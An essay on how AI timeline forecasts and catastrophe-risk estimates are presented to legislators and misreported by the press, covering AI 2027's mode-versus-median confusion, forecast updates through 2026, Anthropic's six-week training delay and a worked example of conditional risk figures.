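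The year in the title was the one the team thought most likely, which statisticians call the mode. It was earlier than the team members' medians, the dates by which they thought the forecast milestone had an even chance of being reached. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance that a milestone comes before 2027, 22% that it comes in 2027, 18% in 2028 and smaller chances for each later year. The mode is 2027, but the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of that year is only 34%, and the median is in 2028.

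Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, explains that the team kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". *AI 2027* does warn readers that the events of 2027 might unfold up to five times faster or slower.

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), though it is unclear from this alone whether he took it as a forecast. The host of the Lawfare podcast seems to have done so, asking Kokotajlo, "what future can we expect?" Kokotajlo replied that it was a "scenario forecast" and just one of many possibilities.

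The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, then changed its estimates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
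| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers overstated the change. The Guardian's headline said that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian and others had compared the old mode with a new median, and had presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. It accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed the medians prominently. Ferguson was also reported to have made a U-turn in March 2020, but his projections had not changed, whereas Kokotajlo had moved his median by more than two years.

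During 2026 the estimates moved back toward earlier dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

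On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified in person to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that AI companies were trying to automate their entire research process and might succeed any year now. He put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

That estimate was out of date after six weeks. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably take over AI research at some point in 2027. They had not expected METR's result. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

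The new forecast was made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the post urged companies and governments to slow down. But the post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omitted the condition. Nine days later, the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts said superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline was suitably uncertain about the date but did not mention a slowdown either.

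The AI Futures Project labelled its next scenario more clearly, calling *AI 2040: Plan A* "a recommendation, not a prediction" when it announced it in July 2026. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 only because the American and Chinese governments delay it. But the title still includes a year, so someone who sees only the title could think the group had moved its forecast back by thirteen years.

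### A median that assumes AGI comes this century

In June 2026 legislators could also find a much later date in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute had asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, assuming it happened, the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

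The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't come this century. When that is included, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the institute's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is approximate because medians from a group of people do not combine exactly.

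The institute explained the condition in its text but wrote in its heading that experts expected AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A hurried reader would take that to mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. The question is also easy to misreport because it is about what the panel will agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report on the panel after readers found an error in the framing of a similar question.

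Different definitions do not explain the gap between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's dates, because the institute set the lower bar. Its AGI has to outperform only the 90th percentile of professionals in each mainly non-physical occupation, not the top experts. The institute closed its survey on 11 May, six months before METR's finding changed the other group's views. The experts had expected that by the end of 2026 an AI system would complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, and METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May.

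### What a six-week delay would change

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) both reported the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

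The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, so the company loses little progress. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The two news stories appeared before the estimate, so they could not have reported it.

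Amodei had suggested a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future models. He compared the delay with the lead one company has over another, while Lifland estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Legislators could easily misread either number. Someone who hears "six weeks" may think that AI as a whole will arrive six weeks later, and someone who hears "two to three days" may decide that slowing development achieves nothing, although Lifland's estimates for a different measure count against that.

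| Waiting period | Assumption | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | It applies throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland called the assumptions about the longer period generous. They are still more useful to a legislator than a date for superintelligence, because they compare measures that Congress could adopt, as Report 9's tables did for Parliament. Such comparisons may also be more reliable than the dates. If a model puts the milestone two years too early both with and without the waiting period, subtracting one date from the other cancels the error, but an error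 about how companies would use the waiting time would remain.

### How far the comparison with epidemics holds

Imperial's team knew how infections lead to deaths and roughly how many patients would fill the hospitals, but AI forecasters do not know the equivalent threshold. For some time, the AI Futures Project predicted the automation of coding from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of that threshold from three years to one because a new model impressed him. This was a reasonable judgement, not a measurement like the antibody surveys that tested Imperial's fatality ratio.

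Feedback on AI scenarios is also slower. Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths proved wrong within weeks, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo took ten months to publish their first grades for *AI 2027*. The grades covered only the pace of progress. Nobody has observed a disaster like the one in the scenario's race ending, while modellers in March 2020 could look at the outbreaks in Wuhan and northern Italy.

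A projected death toll is also easier to check than a projected risk. A modeller who projects 20,000 deaths is clearly wrong if 40,000 people die. But if a witness puts the chance of a catastrophe at 16% and a decade passes without one, that is the outcome the witness thought most likely. It is only weak evidence that the risk was zero rather than 16%.

Epidemic projections and AI scenarios are most alike in that legislators who act on a warning can prevent the outcome it describes. If Congress had responded to Amodei in 2023 by requiring safety tests, and the tests had kept dangerous systems off the market, critics could have cited the absence of attacks by 2026 as proof that he had exaggerated, much as Fauci cited an Ebola projection to Congress. But a forecaster can also wrongly credit the warning for every disaster that doesn't happen, so both sides need to agree beforehand on what would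 count against the projection.

However, legislators have less control over the condition in an AI scenario than in an epidemic one. A government can close its own schools and shops, but an American law would not bind a Chinese AI lab. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement, while Amodei puts much less emphasis on such an agreement. A witness who presents a "regulation" scenario therefore has to say whose regulation it is and which developers it covers.

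A warning about AI can also increase the danger. People who heard that hospitals would overflow had no reason to spread the virus faster, but a legislator who hears that superintelligence is two years away may want either to slow it down or to have the country build it first. Amodei raised both concerns in his 2023 testimony, asking for safety tests and for measures to maintain the American lead. A projection that gives only the date could therefore encourage the race the witness is warning about.

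### What a witness can do differently

The condition should be in the same sentence as the number, and probably before it. IHME put its condition in a heading, and many people quoted the number without it. Amodei put his at the end of a long sentence, where he could cut it without damaging the grammar. A sentence that opens with "Without mandatory testing" is harder to shorten this way. No experiment has tested whether the order makes a difference, but changing it takes no extra work.

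When a scenario depends on a condition that nobody in the room controls, such as the pace of technical progress, the witness should give the condition's probability or say that they have no estimate. Schroeder found that IHME never argued that all the states would adopt strict distancing, and readers had to guess whether it expected them to. When the legislators control the condition, the witness should give one projection for each choice, since legislators do not need an outsider's estimate of how they will vote.

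The policy choices compared in AI scenarios should match the decision legislators face. In March 2020, the White House's two projections could not show the effect of the 30-day extension the president was considering. AI scenarios can have the same problem if they compare unrestricted development with a worldwide halt when the bill before the committee would only require tests. CFG, a European think tank, has published five AI scenarios, each with two endings and a list of its assumptions. All ten endings would suit a planning exercise, but a witness with five minutes to testify would do better to present two.

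Few AI forecasters have a simulation that can produce numbers for such choices, but they can survey people instead. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI would speed up progress, and how that would affect society, under certain hypothetical conditions. A committee's staff could commission a similar survey for a draft bill. The answers would still be opinions, and the pilot's panel of eighteen people was small.

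Every projection should also come with an expiry date and a list of observations that would change it sooner. Ferguson gave MPs a figure from older model runs when his team was already raising its estimate of R0, and Kokotajlo's 50% figure was out of date by mid-November. Kokotajlo could have told senators in September that evidence that AI was already making research 1.5 times as fast would make his projected date earlier. The committee's staff would then have known in November that the figure in their notes was out of date.

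Publishing the derivation matters more for AI than it did for the epidemic, because some of the witnesses sell the product. In September 2026, Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his warnings had drawn accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators. Two months later his company, Anthropic, raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. Legislators cannot judge whether such a witness is overstating AI's power in order to impress investors or understating its risks to protect sales, but independent experts can check a published calculation. Biological weapons are an exception, since the details could help an attacker. Amodei's offer of private briefings was sensible there, but independent reviewers with security clearance should also see the evidence.

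A witness should also expect to be asked about someone else's estimate. Tlaib asked Fauci whether Congress's doctor was wrong, and senators have since asked similar questions about AI. At a hearing of the Senate health committee, the chair asked whether an often-quoted 10% to 20% risk of catastrophe was an exaggeration. A researcher said no, and that the true risk was probably a lot higher than 20%. One summary of the exchange on Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings, describes this as the risk of ending civilisation. Another summary on the site adds that the higher figure applies if development continues without regulation, which is the most important part of the answer for a senator deciding whether to regulate.

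### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A witness defines a catastrophe as an event caused by AI that kills more than a million people before 2037. The witness thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast and a 70% chance that it will be slow. Under current law, the risk of a catastrophe is 40% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. The overall risk is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%.

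A cautious expert might tell the committee, "In a fast-progress scenario, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2037 could be as high as 40%." The likely headline is "Expert tells Congress of 40% risk of AI catastrophe". The expert's statement is accurate, but the headline's figure is more than two and a half times the expert's overall estimate of the risk.

Giving only the total of 15.5% would avoid that error but create others. It hides the fact that more than three quarters of the risk comes from fast progress. If new evidence later raised the chance of fast progress to 60%, the total would rise to 26%, and newspapers could report that the witness had changed their mind about the danger, when they had changed only their estimate of how fast AI is moving. Most importantly, the committee can't learn from the total how the bill would affect the risk, even if the bill requires safety tests and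 the witness has evidence that such tests would halve the risk at either speed.

| | Fast progress (30% likely) | Slow progress (70% likely) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 40% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Mandatory safety tests | 20% | 2.5% | 7.75% |

The witness could then say: "If Congress leaves the law as it is, I put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2037 at about 16%. If Congress requires safety tests, I put the risk at about 8%. Both figures assume a 30% chance of fast progress, and I am not estimating whether the bill will pass. I will revise them by next June, or sooner if AI doubles the speed of AI research."

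A reporter might turn this into "Safety tests could halve risk of AI catastrophe, expert says", which still conveys the choice Congress faces. A less careful reporter might drop the condition and write "Expert sees 16% risk of AI catastrophe". That is much less misleading than the 40% headline, because 16% is the witness's overall estimate under current law. A witness can check any sentence before the hearing by deleting the condition and seeing how wrong the rest is.

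The written statement should add a range. If the chance of fast progress is between 20% and 50%, the risk under fast progress between 20% and 60%, and the risk under slow progress between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is about 6% to 35% under current law and about 3% to 18% with the tests. The same unknowns raise or lower both figures together, and the tests halve the risk throughout, so the overlap between the ranges does not mean that the tests could make no difference. An opponent of the bill would have a stronger argument in questioning the evidence for the halving.

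If a senator then says that another expert has put the risk at 40% and asks, "Is he wrong?", the witness can reply: "He is right if progress is fast and the law stays as it is. I think there is a 30% chance of fast progress, so my overall figure is 16%. The bill in front of you would lower it to about 8%."
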